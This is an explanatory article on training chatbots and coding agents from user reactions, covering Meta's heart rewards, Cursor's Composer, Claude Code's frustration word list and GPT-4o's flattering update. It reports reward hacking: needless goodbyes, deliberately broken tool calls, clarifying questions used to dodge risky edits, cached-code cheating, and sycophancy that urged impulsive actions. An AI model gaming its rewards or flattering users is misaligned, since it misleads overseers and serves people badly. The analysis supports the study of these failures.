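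A developer can make up for errors like these with more data. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, found that for a standard learning algorithm, the number of examples that guarantees a good result grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − a − b)², which is about 2.8 here. They also showed how to remove the bias when the error rates are known. Here, the developer would replace each positive label with 1.5 and each negative one with about −0.17, so that the labels average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

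The calculation changes if a depends on the kind of answer. Suppose that refusing a certain type of request is right 90% of the time, but users complain in 80% of those cases. When the refusal is wrong, they always complain. Its average label is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18.

Another kind of answer is right only half the time, but users' reactions always match whether it is right, so it averages 0.5. A reward model that learns these averages will give the worse kind of answer a higher score, and more data would only make its estimates of the averages more precise. This happens when users complain about more than 44% of the justified refusals, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5.

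Varying error rates don't always reverse a ranking. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove that under certain conditions the order is preserved if errors are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as cases get clearer. Annotators who struggle with difficult examples might make errors of this kind. Complaints about refusals don't follow that pattern, because users may object even when the model clearly should have refused.

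A developer who knew the error rate for refusals could recover the original 0.9 here by dividing 0.18 by 0.2, but finding that rate requires checking refusals separately. Peng and colleagues inspected 100 of their final examples and saw little noise. A random sample of that size from the uncorrected data would have had a 74% chance of containing none of the 572 refusals.

ImplicitRM addresses a different problem, in which users like an answer but don't react. In the refusal example, every user reacts, but the reactions give the wrong indication of whether the answer was good.

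### How people react to refusals

The 80% in the example is invented, but experiments support the idea that refusals draw complaints whether or not they are right. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine making requests to a chatbot, each with an assigned innocent or malicious motive, and to rate prepared answers. Participants preferred full answers whatever their assigned motive. Those assigned a malicious motive reacted more negatively to justified refusals than those assigned an innocent motive did to unjustified ones. If real users behave the same way, an angry reply is no evidence that the model was wrong to refuse. But the participants were playing a part, and people with real malicious motives may react differently.

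The wording of a refusal also mattered. A vague answer that gave general information but nothing usable caused less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. The error rate a therefore varies even among justified refusals, and a reward model trained on users' reactions would probably learn to favour evasive answers over honest refusals.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user writes again. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and the estimate relies on this variation. In 7 of the 13 groups of conversations with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six groups showed no clear effect.

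Simply comparing refused users with other users can be very misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whether or not they are refused. For one model, Koala, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the difference fell to 3 points after adjusting for what they had asked.

In a group of GPT-3.5 conversations chosen for risky requests, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. WildReward's labeller could classify such a message as a rejection, but the "replied" rule that Pang and colleagues tested on BlenderBot would label the refusal as good because the user replied. If the user leaves instead, WildReward gets no example.

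Preference pairs have the same weakness. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while other answers won 36%. A company that bought ordinary comparisons from the public would also need to check refusals separately.

### Different readings of the same logs

The error rates also depend on what a developer counts as feedback, which researchers disagree about. In Peng and colleagues' initial count, gpt-oss-120b classed 17% of WildChat follow-ups as negative, 1% as positive and the other 82% as neutral, so 18% counted as feedback. When Liu and colleagues' hand labels are added up turn by turn, 165 of 179 follow-ups from WildChat (92%) and 106 of 148 from LMSYS-Chat-1M (72%) contain feedback. Other results in their study imply lower shares, but even the lowest, about a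 quarter, is above the 18% in the automatic count.

Some of the difference comes from the samples. The hand-labelled WildChat sample is small, and almost half of its follow-ups come from the fifth turn or later, where complaints may be more common. Peng and colleagues filtered out many ordinary messages and told their labeller to choose neutral when in doubt. People may also recognise complaints that a program misses, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested an automatic detector.

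But much of the difference comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count requests for clarification, such as asking the model to label the y-axis of a plot, as complaints. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement and therefore as implicit approval, although their written instructions also require some expression of interest or enthusiasm. Without it, the question counts as neutral, unless the labeller uses the exception and judges the answer itself.

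*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) goes further in interpreting follow-up messages as approval. Its method rates an exchange more favourably if the user carries on without correcting the answer or repeating a preference. It also counts the word "continue" as positive, so a request to "continue from 17 step" counts in the model's favour.

These choices can determine which kind of answer a reward model scores higher. Suppose short facts and long explanations are both right 80% of the time, and users ask a follow-up question after 10% of the facts and 40% of the explanations, whether or not the answer was right. In all other cases, the user's reaction correctly indicates whether the answer was right.

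| Average label | Short facts | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions count as complaints | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Follow-up questions count as approval | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Follow-up questions left out | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first rule trains an assistant to avoid explaining things, and the second rewards it for answers that leave people with more to ask. Leaving the questions out treats the two kinds of answer equally, but it discards a fifth to a half of the data for some subjects, and it works only if people ask questions as often after right answers as after wrong ones.

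## Meta's heart reactions: a chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a message to add a heart. A heart is more like a rating than a typed thank-you is, but it is optional, and users often add one to end a conversation warmly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its model to get more hearts. The model got more hearts after training, but it also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving.

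### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a cue that was clearly positive, common enough to train on and related to long-term satisfaction. They tested how hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down related to whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for the number of messages users sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

Users had 8% higher odds of staying when the share of messages they gave hearts to was ten percentage points higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. An 8% increase in odds is small, raising a 40% chance of staying to about 42%. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference, since users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages.

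The comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that a chatbot with more hearts will keep more users. People who enjoy talking to an AI may both give more hearts and come back more often.

### Training a model to predict hearts

The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a message would get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation. They labelled messages that got a heart as 1 and all others as 0, although the lack of a heart doesn't mean that the user disliked the message.

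A million ordinary messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10% of the training examples. This inflates the model's scores. A model that learned the new mixture perfectly would score a message at 10% if its real chance of a heart was 0.1%, and at 18% if its real chance was 0.2%. The order of the scores stays the same, which is what matters when training picks the best of several answers.

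To check how much the lack of preference pairs mattered, they also took a public dataset of pairs, kept one answer from each and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs. But those labels came from people who had compared two answers, while a heart may be a reaction to something earlier in the conversation.

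On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model had an AUROC of 0.85, so it would score a random message with a heart above a random one without a heart 85% of the time. Hearts are more common in some kinds of conversation, such as those where users bond with the AI, so the model could have done well partly by recognising the kind of conversation. The result therefore doesn't show that it could rank different answers to the same question.

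Han and colleagues had ten versions of Meta's chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores for each version. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users reacted with a heart when Meta had tested those versions on real users. The researchers concluded that Meta could use the score, along with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide whether to release a new model.

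### Three versions tested on users

The researchers then used the heart model to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Two other reward models, both trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety. There were three training runs, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline run, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

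For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate answers. Training made the highest-scoring one more likely, within a limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. Meta adapted its method from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), where the weights control how strongly each set of prompts affects the model, not how several scores for one answer are combined. If Han and colleagues kept this feature, as their description suggests, the helpfulness model did not affect which answers scored highest on the heart prompts.

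Meta tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart model, compared with baseline | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
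| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that these increases amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase is 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give several hearts. The aggressive version's increase is much clearer, with an interval of about 19% to 37%.

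Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentage changes in a reward model's score are hard to interpret, because adding the same number to every score would change the percentages without changing how the answers rank. Preference rates are easier to interpret. By the usual formula for preference pairs, the aggressive version's 0.25-point drop means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the rate is about 52%.

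Some of this loss may have come from diluting the helpfulness training, which made up 70% of the weight in the baseline but 54% in the aggressive version. Han and colleagues didn't train a version with the same dilution and no heart reward, so the effect of the heart reward itself is unclear.

The most visible change was in tone. The models trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The length of their answers changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers don't report whether more users came back, which was the reason for choosing hearts.

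### Goodbye at every turn

Han and colleagues reproduce a conversation with the aggressive version in which the user types gibberish four times in a row. Each time, the model says goodbye and promises to be there if the user needs anything in future. Once, it also says "You're welcome!", although the user hasn't thanked it. Another user replies "ok" to a farewell and gets a second one. These farewells were most common when the user's message was unclear or contained no instruction.

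The researchers found no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, because it didn't repeat its goodbyes in this way. But it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot partway through a conversation. The baseline asks how it can help. The moderate version's answer, which has the higher heart score, says that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The problem had therefore begun at the lower weight, and increasing the weight made it easier to notice.

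The cause was in the training data. People give hearts when a conversation ends warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the logs, most of those goodbyes probably came when the user was leaving. The heart model had the conversation as context, so it could in principle have learned that timing matters. But if the chatbot rarely said goodbye too early, the logs contained few examples of early goodbyes that got no heart.

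Suppose the woman in the bread example tells the chatbot that her oven has no fan and asks what temperature to use. She still wants to ask about the baking time. The model writes four candidates, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Heart score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| "Set it to 220°C, because your oven has no fan." | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| "Set it to 180°C." | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| "220°C. Shall we work out the baking time too?" | 0.06 | 2.0 |
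| "180°C will be perfect! Happy baking, take care, bye!" | 0.18 | 0.4 |

On a heart prompt, the last candidate wins. Training then makes that whole answer more likely, including the wrong temperature. The candidate that offers more help ranks lowest, although it suits the user best.

Choosing from four candidates also makes a rare behavior more common. If 0.72% of candidates contain "bye", about 2.8% of groups of four contain at least one that does. A reward model that always scored that candidate highest would make "bye" about four times as common in the chosen answers as in the candidates. If the model learned to say it that often, another round of selection would raise the rate to about 11%. The real increase was slower, since the aggressive version reached only 2.8% after about 10,000 training steps. The heart model didn't always score a goodbye highest, and the other two rewards and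 the limit on drift also slowed the increase.

The goodbyes probably earned few of the extra hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 20,800 more messages per million than the baseline. If each of those had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, they would have added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The cheerful tone and warm closings without the word "bye" probably account for most of the rest, so removing the word would fix the most obvious symptom but leave most of the incentive in place.

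### False answers and proper refusals

Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers only when they believed them, and a false answer that they believed could get a heart too. The researchers concluded that the heart model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. The researchers tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. WildReward's developers had more success correcting the labels of refusals that users had complained about. With hearts, a refusal gets the same 0 as the 99.9% of messages that nobody reacted to, so the labels that need correcting are harder to find.

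Meta kept the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. Han and colleagues give no margin of error for the increase, but it fits their general finding that hearts and safety were negatively correlated.

### Why a correlation of 0.95 gave no warning

Meta hadn't trained any of the ten earlier versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation showed that the heart model could predict hearts for ordinary chatbots. The model then correctly predicted that both new versions would earn more hearts, but the correlation couldn't show whether the extra hearts would come from better conversations.

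Comparing hearts with the quality of the conversations across the same ten versions might not have helped either. Suppose a chatbot's heart rate depends on its quality, Q, and on how often it says goodbye, G:

H = Q + 2G.

If Q and G vary independently from one version to another, the correlation between hearts and quality is

corr(H, Q) = sd(Q) / √(sd(Q)² + 4 × sd(G)²),

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies. If goodbyes vary only a tenth as much as quality, the correlation is 1 / √1.04, or about 0.98. It is this high because all ten versions say goodbye about equally often, even though a one-unit increase in G adds twice as many hearts as the same increase in Q. Training doesn't keep G constant. If saying goodbye is easier to learn than giving better answers, G will rise first.

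*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this problem into its definition of reward hacking. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under a starting policy, which is how the system behaves before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true goal worse off than under that starting policy. In a driving example, higher average speeds normally go with shorter commutes, but a policy trained on speed did worse than typical human drivers. By this definition, a high correlation at the start does not protect against reward hacking.

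If we treat annotators' helpfulness scores as the true goal, Meta's aggressive version fits the definition. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, but helpfulness fell as they put more weight on hearts. They discovered the goodbyes by training versions with different weights and reading their responses, which is a better test than a correlation among models not optimised for hearts.

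### Counting hearts only when an answer is helpful

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect a goodbye to meet that condition when the user is ready to leave, but not at every turn. In the bread example, a minimum helpfulness score of 1.5 would leave only the two answers that give 220°C. The plain one would win because its heart score is higher, so training would no longer favour the goodbye but would still discourage the offer of more help. The rule also depends on the helpfulness model's accuracy. If the model failed to account for fan ovens and scored the cheerful wrong answer 1.6, that answer would win again.

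Meta already had a way to impose such conditions. Xu and colleagues' version of the training discards any candidate that fails a check, such as whether code runs, before choosing the highest-scoring one. In a related version, removing all the checks caused performance on two coding tests to drop sharply after about 180 training steps.

Meta's later paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025, so some of this work may have overlapped with the heart experiments. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but concluded that such models were unsuitable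 as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

The thumbs-up data had an "ending bias": users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. Users also tended to react to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. The models could also score well by recognising the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood instead of judging the latest answer.

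Meta ended up using only the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation as extra scores for choosing training examples, with annotators' preferences providing the main reward. Selecting for thumbs up may favour responses that end the conversation, while selecting for continued conversation favours responses that keep the user talking, so the two may partly offset each other. Neither signal measures whether the user got what they needed. Nie and colleagues were trying to increase engagement and didn't test the helpfulness condition.

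Meta's twelfth version also shows that annotators' preferences can be over-optimised. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test, the measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta then capped the win rate on the reward model at 65% for later versions.

The closest test of the proposed remedy comes from the Chinese platform RedNote. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained a model that writes answers to search queries, using the reward

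R = B × U.

B combines scores for essentials such as factual accuracy, and it is small if any of them is close to zero. U is a weighted average of qualities that make an answer useful and appealing. Suppose one answer scores 0.6 for B and 0.5 for U, and another scores 0.2 and 1. The second has the higher simple average, 0.60 to 0.55, but the first has the higher product, 0.30 to 0.20.

Multiplying the scores instead of taking a weighted sum raised the score for avoiding made-up claims from 0.971 to 0.984 and the one for usability from 0.860 to 0.910. These results are weaker evidence because the same system also provided the training reward. In a live test, users repeated their searches 2.8% less often than with the earlier model, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the weighted sum on users. The scores also came from rules and language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method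 works with heart reactions.

*ReCode* (2025) applies a similar condition to programming. A reward model scores the reasoning behind the code, but the score counts only if the code passes its tests. This condition is easier to enforce than a helpfulness threshold because running the code doesn't depend on another model's score.

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, used many user behaviours instead of a single reaction. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of behaviour, including appreciation, complaints, new insights and returning on later days. They gave 26 of these positive or negative weights and used the total to choose between answers. In a live test, the resulting chatbot brought more users back.

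Whether people return is also an imperfect measure of success. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding only signs that the user agreed with the chatbot achieved 95% of the full mixture's improvement in predicted return. Rewarding agreement and similar reactions made users' messages shorter. Those messages also expressed distress less often, which the researchers attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

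## Coding assistants: Cursor's rewards from user reactions and Claude Code's list of angry words

People react to an AI coding assistant both in what they write to it and by keeping, changing or deleting the code it writes. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its own models on these reactions. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, uses a much simpler method, which is to check users' messages for angry words and count them.

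### Training on live users

Cursor first tried this with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

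0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, so they train on real users instead. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then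 runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, and speed matters because reactions to an older version are a poorer guide to how the current one should change.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
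| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three improved, but Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. The first two may also have been part of the training reward, which would make them weaker evidence that users got better code.

### Code that stays in the project

Whether a programmer keeps an assistant's edit is usually better evidence of satisfaction than what they say about it. A programmer can thank an assistant for broken code without consequence, but they will probably run any code they keep, and colleagues may review it. Politeness and sarcasm also don't affect the measurement. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define the "Keep Rate" as the share of the agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the software that connects models to the editor.

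But users sometimes keep code they know is flawed because fixing it would be more work, as one commenter pointed out in a discussion of Cursor's announcement on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Suppose Composer makes 1,000 edits, of which 800 are correct and stay. Users fix 150 of the 200 flawed ones and leave the other 50, so 850 edits stay. A 2.28% increase in the Keep Rate would mean that about 19 more stay. The model could achieve that by getting about 26 more edits right. It could also reach the same Keep Rate by getting no more right but making its flaws more tedious to fix, so that users fix 131 of them instead of 150.

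Some flaws also appear only after the training cycle ends. Cursor says Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. Among the lines that someone later changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days. Those lines had already passed review, so edits just made in Cursor probably change sooner. But a bug that users discover after a month can't affect a reward calculated the same day.

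A later change also doesn't mean that the original code was bad. Of the commits (saved sets of changes) that modified agents' code, only 35.6% were bug fixes, while 38.3% were improvements or new features.

The result can also depend on how developers count. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 contributions, one with 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later and 99 with ten lines each that nobody touches. Someone has then changed 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions. A later study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analysed similar data in 88 ways. In 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, people modified code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, sooner than human code. This was true in only three of the comparisons once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

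### Broken tool calls

Cursor reported two cases in which Composer raised its reward without helping users. The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions an agent writes to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoided the penalty.

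Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but the rewards are enough to explain them. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and Composer succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. These are the average rewards:

| What the model does | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the task | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Breaks the call, example discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

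A discarded example has no direct effect on training, much like a reward of 0. But real attempts at hard tasks lose points on average, so training makes them less likely and makes the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely.

Discarding the examples also hides the problem. Given 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, a model that honestly attempted them all might succeed 55 times. If it broke its calls on every hard task, it would succeed only 45 times, but the success rate in the remaining data would rise from 55% to 90%.

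Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the table, the model then loses less reward on average by trying a hard task than by breaking the call.

### Questions in place of edits

The second failure came from a part of the reward based on Composer's edits. Composer couldn't lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged asking, however rarely Composer edited.

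Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it. The fourth column shows the original reward for a question, and the last column shows one possible fix, a small penalty for asking.

| Request | Chance the user keeps the edit | Edit | Question, no cost | Question, with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Clear but hard | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
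| Ambiguous | 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |

Without a penalty for asking questions, the model does best by asking about both the hard request and the ambiguous one, but with the penalty it asks only about the ambiguous one. The right penalty is difficult to choose, because the model would still ask a needless question about a clear request that was even harder.

Tab's simplified reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which makes sense because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. A Composer user has asked for an edit, so not making one is often a failure.

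This failure can improve the measures Cursor reported. With 100 requests of each kind, a model that always edits would have 160 of its 300 edits kept, or 53%. A model that edits only the easy requests would have 90 of 100 kept, or 90%, but fewer users would get a working edit from the first reply. Dissatisfied follow-ups might fall too, since a user who answers a question isn't necessarily complaining.

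Cursor noticed the problem because it was also monitoring how often Composer edited code. Without a correction, that rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor changed the reward to stabilize the rate but didn't publish the new formula. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test that checks whether the model edits code when the user only wanted an answer. That test alone wouldn't catch this problem, because a model that edits too little would pass it.

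### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. If the reward "truly captures what users want", they write, then raising it must produce a better model.

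That conclusion follows if its condition holds, but the condition didn't hold in either failure. Users faced with a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example, so their annoyance couldn't lower the reward. Users who got a needless question had no bad edit to undo. Cursor found the second problem through monitoring, using a measure that the reward didn't include.

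Real users prevent some kinds of cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from the code. In one case it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. This wouldn't work when a user asks for a new feature, because there is no finished version on the computer to recover. But Cursor caught the cheating with monitoring tools, so cheating in simulations can also be detected without relying on the score.

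Users also can't object to failures they don't notice, and they might not notice a security hole for months. Some users may want to mislead the model. Another commenter on Hacker News asked whether a small group could repeatedly choose a malicious software library until Composer began recommending it to everyone.

### Live training after Composer 1.5

In later accounts, live training is a finishing step. The Composer 2 technical report says the model's reinforcement learning used simulated coding tasks, with added rewards for style and communication and penalties for poor tool calls. Cursor's researchers still had to watch the model for odd habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and add new rewards to correct them.

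Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor was also continuing to train on signs that users were "happy or sad" with the model's work. He called the method inefficient and said it could only improve a model that was already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't react to it. Cursor wouldn't discuss its reward in detail.

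According to the same interview, another weakness is that a real request produces only one attempt, so a low reward may mean that the model did badly or just that the task was hard. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or even 128 times, which shows whether an attempt was better or worse than usual.

The Composer 2.5 announcement doesn't mention live training, but it describes a more precise way to correct bad tool calls. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point of the mistake and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint. This resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation, but uses a hint written for the purpose instead of a user's reply.

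### Claude Code's list of angry words

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code checks users' messages against a fixed list of swear words, insults and complaints, and appears to log matching messages as negative.

Alex Kim, an independent developer who had analyzed the leak in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), told the magazine that the log doesn't change the model's behavior. Kim called the log a product health metric, which shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, gave a similar explanation, which Tangermann quotes in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*. Cherny said the count appears on a dashboard and is one of the signals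 Anthropic uses to judge whether people are having a good experience.

Matching words costs far less than running a language model on every message. A commenter on Slashdot (2026), another technology forum, posted what was said to be the full list, quoting an answer from Claude. If that version is accurate, the list would treat these invented messages as follows:

| Message | Complaint about the assistant? | Flagged? |
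|---|---|---|
| "this sucks, you deleted the wrong file" | Yes | Yes |
| "Thanks, but it still deletes the wrong file. Could you check again?" | Yes | No |
| "Brilliant, now it deletes my files even faster" | Yes | No |
| "This is terrible" | Yes | No |
| "damn it, the typo was mine all along" | No | Yes |
| "Add a test review that says 'horrible service'" | No | Yes |

Claude Code's word list misses polite and sarcastic complaints because they contain no angry words. It includes "horrible" on its own but "terrible" only after a swear word. A match also doesn't show whether someone is swearing at the assistant, at their own bug or not at all.

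Cursor instead has a language model read users' replies. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting an error report as a reliable sign of failure. A language model can recognize these cues even when the user writes no angry words, but the cues can also mislead, for example when the error comes from code that the agent never touched.

Rahman and colleagues' work on code changes suggests that word lists can be much less accurate than language models. When three language models sorted commits by purpose, their labels matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other (κ of 0.69 to 0.72), compared with 0.38 for keyword rules. In an earlier study, the researchers found that a rule searching for "auth", as in authentication, could also match the "Co-authored-by" line that credits a commit's contributors. The list posted on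 Slashdot avoids this mistake by matching only whole words.

A crude word list can be useful on a dashboard even if its flags would make poor training labels. Suppose 10% of messages are complaints about the assistant, and the list flags 5% of those and 0.5% of all other messages. It then flags 0.95% of messages, and only about half of the flags are correct. Used as training labels, the flags would miss 95% of the complaints and wrongly mark many good answers as bad. But if complaints rose to 12% of messages, the flagged share would rise to 1.04%, so the dashboard would still show the increase. This works only if the error rates stay the same. If a new release attracted people who swear more, the flagged share would rise even if the assistant were just as good.

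## GPT-4o's flattering update: sincere approval from users who were not well served

Users can sincerely approve of answers that serve them badly. This can happen even with a thumbs-up, which shows what users feel more reliably than a count of angry words because they are rating the answer directly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

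### What OpenAI changed and what its tests found

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, but it doesn't name the ratings as the sole cause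 or estimate how much they contributed. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. A user plans to put all his savings into a friend's café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

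Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some experienced staff who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Users' approval was weak evidence that the model served them better, because training had already rewarded the model for earning approval.

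OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also said it would take staff impressions more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

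### Training on simulated users

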